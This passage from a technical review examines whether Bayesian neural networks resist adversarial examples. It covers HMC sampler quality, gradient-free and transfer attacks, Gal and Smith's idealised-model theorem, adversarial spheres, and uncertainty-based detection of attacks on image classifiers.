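These results establish that standard BNNs aren't robust at the conventional radii, but they can't rank the inference methods because every method fails. They also wouldn't reveal a modest advantage at smaller radii, though the team's separate tests at those radii found no marked advantage.

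### How close the HMC run came to the posterior

The HMC row matters most to the argument, since the other three methods might fail only because they approximate the posterior badly. HMC is supposed to rule out that explanation, but the way it was run makes it a weaker test than "gold standard" suggests.

Some of the reported details are inconsistent. The appendix describes a run on 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images that reached about 96% test accuracy, but the table gives 99.26%. The appendix also gives HMC settings only for MNIST, although the table includes a Fashion MNIST result. The appendix may therefore describe a different run from the one in the table. Feng and colleagues report that the network has 100,000 parameters, but the layers they list add up to between 430,000 and 820,000, depending on how the convolutions treat the edge of the image.

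The more serious question is how far the sampler travelled on each iteration. The length of its path is the step size times the number of steps, and the appendix gives 20 steps of 0.001, a path length of 0.02. Izmailov and colleagues recommend

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\pi\,\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. For $\alpha = 1$ this is about 1.57, nearly 80 times as long.

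To see why the length matters, take a single weight that the data don't constrain, with a prior of standard deviation 1. The particle then swings back and forth like a mass on a spring. If it starts at $w$ with a random push $p$, after a path of length $\tau$ it is at

$$w' = w\cos\tau + p\sin\tau$$

At $\tau = \pi/2$ the first term vanishes, so every iteration gives a sample independent of the last. At $\tau = 0.02$ the cosine is 0.9998 and the weight barely changes. The table applies this calculation to published MNIST runs. Its last column gives the number of iterations before a free weight's correlation with its starting value falls to 0.37.

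| HMC run | Steps × step size | Path length | Samples kept | Iterations to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, CNN | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 | 100 | about 5,000 |
| Bortolussi and colleagues, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 10 × 0.002 | 0.02 | 500 | about 5,000 |
| Bortolussi and colleagues, one hidden layer of 512 | 20 × 0.025 | 0.5 | 250 | about 8 |

This simplified model assumes a prior standard deviation of 1 and a sampler that accepts every move. It should still be a fair guide to large networks, because Izmailov and colleagues argue that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior in such networks, and they found that longer paths improved both accuracy and likelihood. They used up to 100,000 steps per iteration, whereas earlier studies had generally used no more than 100.

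A chain with short paths can still find an accurate classifier, since the data strongly constrain the weights that determine accuracy. But in 100 iterations it can't spread out along the directions that the data leave unconstrained. In the model above, an unconstrained weight drifts by about 0.2, while the posterior has a standard deviation of 1. The sampled networks then share most of their leftover slopes, much as the masked copies in Monte Carlo dropout do, and averaging can't cancel a shared slope. If the appendix describes the run correctly, Feng and colleagues tested a tight cluster of networks around one solution, so it isn't surprising that the cluster was vulnerable to attack like a single network. They say that the robustness of larger BNNs trained with HMC remains an open question.

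One can check a sampler by running several chains from different starting points and comparing the spread within each chain with the spread across all of them. If the chains explore the same distribution, the ratio of the two is close to 1. Izmailov and colleagues ran this check on their CIFAR-10 network and found a ratio below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, though some individual weights had very large ratios. The chains therefore mostly agreed in their predictions on ordinary inputs, even though they explored different parts of weight space.

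The differences between chains are clearer on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* compared chains from the same HMC samples on artificially corrupted images and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. One of the three chains did worse than the others on every corruption the paper considered. Random corruption is a much milder test than an attack, but this variation suggests that a single short chain is weak evidence of how a posterior responds to attacked images.

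A better chain might have been slightly more robust, but nothing in the work of Izmailov and colleagues suggests a large effect. Their BNNs classified ordinary test images better than standard networks and deep ensembles did, but generalised surprisingly poorly to test images from a shifted distribution. Sampling the posterior closely therefore didn't make predictions stable even without an attacker. It also took 512 TPU chips, so it does little to support the practical case for BNNs.

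### Results at smaller radii

The most favourable results for HMC come from the network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which has the longest path in the table. Its accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 53 points higher than an ordinary network's. On Fashion MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues used a radius of 0.05, half the conventional one, and the gap was smaller.

| Fashion MNIST, radius 0.05 | Clean accuracy | Resisted FGSM | Resisted PGD | Resisted Carlini–Wagner attack |
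|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary network | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

The longer path may not explain the better robustness. A step of 0.025 is coarse, and HMC rejects moves when its simulation is inaccurate. Izmailov and colleagues saw the average acceptance probability on their 20-layer CIFAR-10 network drop from 72% at a step of 0.00001 to 12.5% at 0.0005. If the sampler with the coarse step rejected most of its moves, its 250 samples would contain many copies of a few networks. The HMC network also has the lowest clean accuracy of the three on both datasets, so it may have underfitted, and a smoother, less accurate classifier can resist small perturbations without averaging.

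According to Feng and colleagues, a 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas compared a BNN trained with HMC to an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and found no difference in robustness. They call this the first negative evidence in the literature.

Some of this disagreement may come from architecture. The HMC networks with favourable results are fully connected. For such networks, the prediction averaged over the exact posterior has zero slope orthogonal to the data whenever the data lie in a linear subspace. The symmetry behind that result can fail for convolutional networks like those Feng and colleagues tested. A fully connected HMC network may therefore have some real advantage at a perturbation size of 0.1 while a convolutional one has none, but no experiment described here varies the architecture with the sampler and attack held fixed.

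### The width of the prior

A BNN's designer chooses its prior, and in 2021 Blaas and Roberts studied whether a better choice would improve robustness. They used mean-field VI on a three-layer fully connected network. Feng and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off between robustness and fit. A narrow prior gave the network a small Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. The network was more robust but couldn't fit the data. A wide prior let it fit the data but made it less robust.

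The Lipschitz constant alone doesn't determine robustness. If the true class leads its nearest rival by a score gap $g$, and that gap can change by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input, then no perturbation smaller than $g/K$ can change the class. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides all its scores by 8, so $K$ and $g$ both fall by a factor of 8 and the distance to the boundary stays the same. A narrow prior therefore helps only if it makes the function smoother relative to its score gaps, and too much smoothing leaves the function unable to separate the classes.

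Feng and colleagues varied the prior variance along with other training settings, and robust accuracy at the conventional radius barely changed. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance on unaltered data hardly depended on the scale of the prior, and that Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussian and logistic priors did about equally well. They concluded that architecture matters more than the prior over weights in determining which functions a BNN favours.

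### Attacks that use no gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient to find an adversarial example, but the ball can contain one even where the gradient is zero. If the gradient vanishes, because the sampled networks' gradients cancel or because the values round to zero, a search that uses only the BNN's outputs may do better. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) tested three attacks that don't use the BNN's own gradient. Wicker and Laurenti also worked on the cancellation theorem.

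Their most successful attack was a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random perturbations inside the ε-ball and add each to the image.
2. Run the BNN on every candidate and score it by the loss.
3. Draw random pairs of candidates and keep the one with the higher loss from each pair.
4. Combine the winners to make new candidates, and randomly alter some of them.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best perturbation.

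This search can succeed even when the gradient at the data is zero. FGSM fails on the earlier classifier, whose score is $1 - 100b^2$ at distance $b$ from the data, because the zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. But if the attacker draws $b$ uniformly at random between −0.3 and 0.3, two thirds of the draws land more than 0.1 from the data, where the class has already changed.

Yuan and colleagues also used zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the slope along each pixel from two evaluations of the loss and then runs PGD with the estimates:

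$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes pixel $i$ alone and $h$ is a small step. For 784 pixels this takes 1,568 evaluations per gradient, each averaged over the posterior. ZOO can estimate a gradient that the code hides, but it doesn't help when the true gradient is zero. In the ideal case of fully connected networks and linear data, the averaged prediction is the same at mirrored points on either side of the data, so for a pixel that is always black the two evaluations are equal for any $h$. The difference is also zero where the loss has rounded to zero at both points.

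The study tested HMC, mean-field VI, two other variational methods and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 units, and the attacks perturbed 500 test images within a radius of 0.1. Under PGD, the HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy, while the SWAG networks fell to about 10%.

The genetic algorithm then found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images still classified correctly after the gradient attack. At that maximum, HMC's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 57%. ZOO did no better than PGD on the HMC networks. On Fashion MNIST, at a radius of 0.05, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC, but PGD was the strongest attack on the other four methods.

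An attacker with full knowledge of a model can do everything that an attacker without gradients can do. When an attack without gradients does better, the gradient attack must have searched poorly. Here PGD also ran for only five steps, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of robustness. The pattern across methods supports the view that PGD struggles most where the posterior samples are best, or where the networks are most saturated, but the experiment can't separate those two causes.

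Yuan and colleagues note that even after the genetic attack, the HMC networks did considerably better than ordinary networks are usually reported to do. That comparison relies on results from another paper, because none of their own five methods is an ordinary network. The HMC networks' accuracy under this attack is also only an upper bound on their accuracy under stronger attacks, and a genetic algorithm is a rather crude way to search 784 dimensions.

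Bortolussi and colleagues later reported that BNNs also resist gradient-free attacks. They ran ZOO on the most accurate networks from their large comparison, and it did least damage to HMC networks, more to variational ones and most to ordinary ones. This is limited support, because ZOO had already failed to improve on PGD against HMC, and they didn't run the genetic algorithm that had succeeded. They also kept the attack settings of the earlier comparison, which used a different radius for each inference method, so the three sets of results aren't directly comparable.

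### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples for one model and uses them on another. Yuan and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN, using the BNN's averaged predictions as labels for the training images. They attacked the imitation with PGD and gave the resulting images to the BNN. Although the attack did not query the BNN while searching for these images, it worked considerably better against HMC on MNIST than PGD on the BNN itself, but not as well as the genetic algorithm.

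That result is a problem for the idea that vanishing gradients protect a BNN. The imitation model has usable gradients because neither averaging nor saturation has removed them. It has also learned roughly where the BNN's prediction changes, and most of that boundary lies between real classes, in directions along which the data vary. Cancellation removes gradient components that point away from the data, so it offers no defence there.

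Transfer also made an attack on Monte Carlo dropout succeed. Feng and colleagues tested a 50-layer dropout network that Smith and Gal built in 2018 to tell cats from dogs, and found that the gradients shrank during a 40-step PGD attack. They switched dropout off, attacked the resulting ordinary network, and used its adversarial examples as the starting point for a further attack on the BNN. Accuracy fell to 2% at a radius of 10/255. The attack needs no extra access, since anyone who has the BNN's weights can switch off its dropout.

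A more realistic attacker might have no access to the posterior. Feng and colleagues list this case as open and point out that it is becoming more relevant as people build BNNs from public pretrained models. An attacker who downloads the same pretrained model has a model closely related to the target.

### Networks too large for a full posterior

The largest network in these comparisons is ResNet-50, and HMC has been used only on much smaller ones. For larger models, a common shortcut is to keep most of the weights fixed and put a distribution only on the last layer. This is often done with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights using the curvature of the loss.

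Making only the last layer random probably adds no robustness, because an attacker can change the features that every sampled last layer receives. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the fixed layers compute, and let the score of class $k$ be $w_k \cdot \phi(x)$, where only $w_k$ is random. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until its features match those of a real picture of a dog. Every sampled last layer then gives the altered cat exactly the scores that it gives the dog, so averaging over last layers would not stop the attack, however accurately they were sampled.

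## The argument that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

Robust accuracy counts every wrong answer, whether or not the BNN was sure of it. A BNN could still be useful if it made mistakes only when it was unsure. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proved that an idealised BNN would behave this way. Its argument concerns confidence and doesn't involve gradients, so it would also cover attackers who don't use them.

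### Their definition of an adversarial example

For a two-class problem, Gal and Smith call a prediction confident if the probability of one class exceeds $1-\gamma$, and they suggest $\gamma = 0.1$. (They write $\epsilon$ for this threshold, but here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius.) An input is adversarial in either of two cases:

- It lies far from the training data but the model classifies it confidently, as when a model labels an image of static as a four with 99% probability. Gal and Smith call these garbage images.
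- It differs slightly from an input that the model classifies confidently, and the model confidently assigns it to the other class.

Under this definition, a perturbation that cuts the probability of the right class from 95% to 20% is not adversarial, because the model gives the wrong class a probability of only 80%. Robust accuracy would count the prediction as an error.

### The two conditions and the proof

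The first condition is that the architecture is invariant to every transformation that leaves the label unchanged. Without it, a model could avoid adversarial examples by being unsure about everything except exact copies of its training images. The second condition is that epistemic uncertainty rises fast enough as inputs move away from the data. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Add every label-preserving transformation of every training input to the training set. Nobody trains on these copies. They only enter the proof, because an invariant network gives them the same output as the originals.
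2. Assume that every network in the posterior gives the right class a probability of 1 on this enlarged set. The averaged prediction then does too.
3. The averaged prediction is continuous, so around each point in the set there is a ball in which it stays confident in the same class.
4. Assume that outside all these balls the epistemic uncertainty exceeds $\mathcal{H}(\gamma)$, the entropy of a prediction exactly at the threshold. For $\gamma = 0.1$ this is 0.325 nats.
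5. Total entropy is never less than its epistemic part, so outside the balls the averaged prediction is not confident.

Every input is therefore either inside a ball, where the BNN is confident and right, or outside, where it is unsure.

The condition in step 4 is demanding. Three networks that give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.289, which fails the test, although their average of 0.6 is far from confident. Taken literally, the condition can't be met by any continuous model. At the outer edge of the region that the balls cover, the averaged prediction is still at least 90% confident, so its total entropy is at most 0.325 and the epistemic part can't be higher. A small change fixes this: if the uncertainty outside that region only has to exceed $\mathcal{H}(0.01)$, or 0.056 nats, the theorem still rules out wrong predictions made with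 more than 99% confidence.

The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are smaller than the attacker's radius, the attacker can move an image out of its ball and get an uncertain prediction, which may be wrong. The BNN is then safe only if its user discards uncertain predictions.

Gal and Smith say they have not proved that an ideal BNN exists. Their assumptions also include most of the conclusion, because they require the model to be right near the data and uncertain elsewhere. The argument's practical value depends on whether real BNNs come close to meeting these assumptions.

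### Whether uncertainty grows away from the data

The case for the second condition comes from Gaussian processes. Networks that agree on the training data can take almost arbitrary values elsewhere, and an average of conflicting predictions is a hedged one. For a Gaussian process, the variance of the function at $x$ after seeing the data is

$$\sigma^2(x) = K(x,x) - K(x,X)\left(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} K(X,x)$$

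With the squared-exponential kernel, the first term is constant and the second shrinks as $x$ moves away from the training inputs $X$. In the earlier example with two data points, moving one unit off the data doubled the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.84. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) compares the second term to an estimate of the data's density, so the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density.

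Gal and Smith acknowledge that this depends on the kernel, and the usual kernels for neural networks behave differently. In an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c$, so if noiseless data determine the output at one image, they also determine it at every brighter or dimmer copy. The epistemic uncertainty about the output is therefore zero along that whole line, even far from the data. Better sampling wouldn't help, because Bayesian inference is already exact here.

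Biases weaken this effect, but D'Angelo and Henning still found that the uncertainty of ReLU networks poorly reflected where the data lay in two-dimensional tests. HMC on finite networks gave similar results to exact inference at infinite width. Networks with a cosine activation did better because their kernel resembles the squared exponential. On pairs of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much less certain about one MNIST test digit than about a Fashion MNIST image. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a similar failure on a regression problem, where ReLU networks fitted with HMC and mean-field VI were no more uncertain in regions left out of training.

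The uncertainty does carry some information about unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC network, trained on CIFAR-10, was better than deep ensembles at recognising images from two other datasets as unfamiliar. But it did worse than specialised detectors on one of them, a set of house-number photographs, even though these are less like CIFAR-10 than the other dataset's images and should be easier to spot.

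D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good predictions can conflict with high uncertainty away from the data. Suppose a model allows only two candidate functions. Once the data rule one out, the model is certain everywhere, including where there are no data. High uncertainty away from the data requires many candidates, and prior knowledge reduces their number. On periodic data, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had about half the test error of one with a squared-exponential kernel, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. This is a difficulty for Gal and Smith's argument, whose first condition is to use as much prior knowledge about symmetries as possible.

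### HMC on images of known density

To test the second condition, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each MNIST image into two numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The two numbers give each image a point on a plane. They kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian at each image's point, and summed the Gaussians into a density. They then drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into images to make the training set. They estimated the density of any image by sampling points and averaging the probability that the decoder would produce the image from each one.

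They first attacked an ordinary convolutional network. As the perturbations grew, the density of the images fell, even while they still looked like the original digits. They then ran HMC on a network of the same type and measured its epistemic uncertainty on images decoded from a regular grid over the plane. The uncertainty correlated strongly with the density and was high where the density was low.

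The decoder generated every image in that grid, so the images all lie on one two-dimensional surface in pixel space. An attacker who changes pixels directly can leave that surface in 782 other directions, which the correlation doesn't test. Gal and Smith tested them with an iterative gradient attack with momentum. They drew a new network from the posterior for every gradient and compared the attack with random noise of the same size.

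| Network | Radius | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Under attack, the ordinary network gave wrong answers with very high confidence, while the BNN made fewer errors and its confidence fell, as the theory predicts. But plain noise changed the BNN's answer on 23% of images at radius 0.2, compared with 3% for the ordinary network, so the attack did little better than noise partly because noise alone changed so many of the BNN's answers. The attack was also noisy because it used only one network per gradient. Later, stronger attacks broke HMC networks on MNIST, though at a radius of 0.3.

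Gal and Smith compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout on the real MNIST data and found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty, regions far from the training data where dropout's epistemic uncertainty was close to zero but HMC's was not. They used these holes in a gradient-free attack that lays a grid over the plane, finds the points where the dropout network's predictions are confident, and decodes those furthest from any training image. In 76% of attempts, this produced garbage images that the network classified with more than 90% confidence, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though the sample was only 15 images.

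Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes. With four networks, the momentum attack's success rate fell from 37% to 26% at radius 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at 0.175. Gal and Smith concluded that the main obstacle was approximate inference and that BNNs needed better inference methods. D'Angelo and Henning's results suggest that better inference would not be enough for ReLU networks, because the exact posterior can also have such holes.

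### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Even if uncertainty tracked density perfectly, it would not reveal adversarial examples that had the same density as ordinary data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset with such examples. It consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point lies on. The data are uniform on each sphere, and no label is ambiguous.

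They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, projecting every step back onto the sphere so that the result was always a valid data point. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that the geometry forces this on any model with a small error rate. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

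$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 0.10, a third of the gap between the spheres.

Gal and Smith respond by building rotation invariance into the model. One training point per sphere then determines the label of the whole sphere, so the model makes no errors on it. Without this invariance, an ideal BNN would avoid confident errors only by being uncertain about most of the sphere.

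### Bayesian adversarial spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, ran approximate Bayesian methods on the same problem with only 1,000 training points. Their model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so the model can represent the right answer exactly. The sampler was slice sampling, which, like HMC, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Carbone and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as evidence about BNNs trained with HMC.

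The attack searched the whole sphere for the point where the model assigned the highest probability to the wrong class. Bekasov and Murray then drew a second set of 1,000 models and tested it on the points that had fooled the first set.

| Method | Average probability of the true class on new data | Worst wrong-class probability | Same points, new set of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit (MAP) | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
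| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

MCMC behaved as Gal and Smith's theory would suggest. It still misclassified the worst point, but with a probability of only 56%, and new samples from the posterior classified it correctly. The Laplace approximation also avoided confident errors, but only because all its predictions were uncertain. The posterior is flat near its peak, because many steep boundaries fit the data equally well, so a Gaussian matched to the curvature there is far too wide.

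Variational inference was nearly as robust as MCMC, although it fitted the posterior visibly badly. It ruled out the large weights that give the steepest and most accurate boundaries. A richer variational family fitted better but was easier to fool, and assigned a wrong class a probability as high as 0.678. A better approximation to the posterior therefore doesn't guarantee better robustness.

The bootstrap ensemble hardly improved on a single model, and points that fooled one ensemble also fooled another. A likely reason is that each resample contains about 63% of the training points, so the models share most of their data. Each model is also a single best fit that makes near-certain predictions, so they share confident mistakes too. Carbone and colleagues' explanation, that resampling varies models only along the data manifold, can't account for this result, because the attack stayed on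 the spheres, which are the data manifold.

The best result came from a prior that lets all the weights share a common mean, which suits a spherical boundary. With this prior, the network correctly classified even the worst point that the attack could find. This supports the first condition, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they knew the true boundary was a sphere.

### Checking the invariance condition

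Nobody knows the equivalent of rotation for real images. A model can confidently classify every valid input only if each one can be produced from a training image by a transformation to which the model is invariant. For photographs of cats, those transformations would have to cover changes of pose, lighting, background and breed. A convolutional network has little built-in invariance beyond a tolerance for small shifts. Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check the condition in practice, since it covers every symmetry of the data.

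Gal and Smith suggest test accuracy as indirect evidence of invariance. A model with zero expected error must be invariant almost everywhere, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, a simple network trained on a million points made no errors on 20 million new ones and had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$. Its decision boundary was still wrong along 325 of the 500 axes, and it had adversarial examples on the spheres.

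The geometry of real images may limit robustness less than the geometry of the spheres does. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. The convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. So the geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to lie as close to the images as they do in trained networks.

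## Detecting adversarial inputs by predictive uncertainty

Gal and Smith's ideal BNN makes errors only where it is unsure, so its user could avoid them by ignoring unsure predictions. The practical version of this idea is selective prediction. The system computes an uncertainty score $s(x)$ for each input, refuses to answer if the score is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise outputs the most probable class:

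$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k\; p(y=k|x,D) & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker now has to change the predicted class and keep the score below the threshold, both within the same ε-ball.

A low threshold detects more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs. Researchers often avoid choosing one threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A value below 0.5 means the BNN tends to assign lower uncertainty to adversarial inputs than to legitimate ones.

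### Variance across dropout passes

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) passed each image through a Monte Carlo dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the predictions as the score. They assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, where the variance should be higher. Their detector combined this score with a non-Bayesian one, which measured how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer.

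They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The legitimate inputs included images with random noise of about the same size as the attack, since a useful detector shouldn't flag every noisy image. With all attacks pooled, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the house numbers.

The results for variance alone were less consistent. The table gives the share of adversarial images that had higher variance than their originals. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start, and JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount.

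| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, run well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian half of the detector failed against the longer BIM attack, which raised the variance on only 4% of images even though it was not designed to avoid a detector. The combined detector still had an AUROC of 0.95 against this attack because the density score fell on almost every image.

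A two-class example shows why running the attack for longer helps. The total uncertainty depends only on the averaged probability of the true class.

| Averaged probability of the true class | Prediction | Total uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 0.056 |

An attack that stops as soon as the predicted label changes leaves the input near the peak of total predictive uncertainty, where it is easiest to detect. If the attack continues, the total falls back to its starting level. Epistemic uncertainty can't exceed the total, so it must be small as well. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern for dropout networks. The networks' uncertainty rose with attack strength only in a low-confidence range,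 where the perturbation was starting to change the prediction.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Two months after Feinman and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout score. It considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters.

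Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $c$ sets how heavily the attacker weighs fooling the network against keeping the change small. The constant $\kappa$ is the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit. At $\kappa=0$ the image just crosses the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ pushes it further into the wrong class, where the network is more confident.

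On MNIST, the dropout score detected 96% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM and JSMA, but only 75% of those made with this stronger attack. The attacker in that test did not know about the detector.

An attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the loss function. Carlini and Wagner did this for a detector that was a second network trained to recognise adversarial images. They attacked the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. An attacker can beat the dropout score by pushing all the sampled networks towards the same wrong class, so that their predictions agree.

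Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The dropout score was the hardest to beat, and Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe it as a partial exception to the general failure. But on CIFAR-10 none of the ten forced the attacker to make a visible change. Carlini and Wagner also warn that attacking a detector with the most obvious loss function often makes it look much stronger than it is, because gradient descent can't make progress on that loss.

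### Four Bayesian methods against a one-step attack

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained networks on MNIST with four approximate inference methods, including mean-field VI and Monte Carlo dropout. They compared three scores: total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that don't predict the most commonly predicted class (0.3 if 70 of 100 networks predict a three).

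The researchers attacked the loss of the averaged prediction with 100 posterior samples, the right target, which several later studies missed. Accuracy fell quickly for all four methods, and all three scores rose with attack strength. Gaussian noise raised the scores similarly. They took this as a sign that the BNNs treat adversarial images as far from the training data, and concluded that uncertainty could be used to detect them.

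They did not build the detector or report how many attacks it would catch. Their only attack, FGSM, takes a single step and often stops where the sampled networks disagree. Their noise tests also gave reason for caution, because the network trained with probabilistic backpropagation, one of the four methods, was highly confident about images that copied the pixel statistics of MNIST but showed nothing recognisable.

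### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal argued that an ambiguous image, such as a digit that could be a one or a seven, should raise the total uncertainty but not the epistemic part, so only a detector that uses the total would give a false alarm.

They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending the digits' compressed codes from an autoencoder produced plausible but ambiguous digits, for which total uncertainty rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Blending the pixels directly produced two overlaid digits, unlike any training image, and both uncertainties rose.

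They also explained why Feinman and colleagues' variance score had worked fairly well. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ is the average over $M$ networks, then replacing $\ln p$ by its approximation $p-1$ in the formula for epistemic uncertainty gives

$$\mathcal{I}(y;w) \approx \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ik}^2 - \bar p_k^{\,2}\right)$$

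This is the variance of the predictions, summed over the classes. For the three networks in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it is 0.253, while the exact value is 0.289.

Their main experiment used ResNet-50, pretrained on a large image collection, to classify photographs as cats or dogs. They replaced the last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, kept the rest fixed, and averaged 20 passes. The legitimate images were test photographs and copies with Gaussian noise. The table gives the results at a radius of 10/255 and the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed. MIM is the iterative attack with momentum.

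| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.7% | 0.529 | 0.480 |
| BIM | 91.7% | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| MIM | 90.7% | 0.661 | 0.053 |

Epistemic uncertainty looked moderately useful for detecting the two iterative attacks and almost useless for detecting FGSM. For the iterative attacks, total uncertainty was lower on attacked images than on legitimate ones in more than 93% of comparisons. A detector that flagged unusually confident predictions would therefore have beaten the epistemic score, at least until attackers learned to stop the iterations earlier.

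Other work also finds that the best score depends on the attack, which a defender does not know when choosing a score. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that epistemic measures did worse than total uncertainty against FGSM but were the best choice against PGD.

Smith and Gal did not consider dropout a convincing defence, and they blamed its crude approximation of Bayesian inference. They did say that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in this experiment BIM changed more of the labels with dropout switched on (91.7%) than with it switched off (75.3%).

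### Errors behind the cats-and-dogs result

Feng and colleagues read the code and found two errors that reinforced each other, besides the double softmax.

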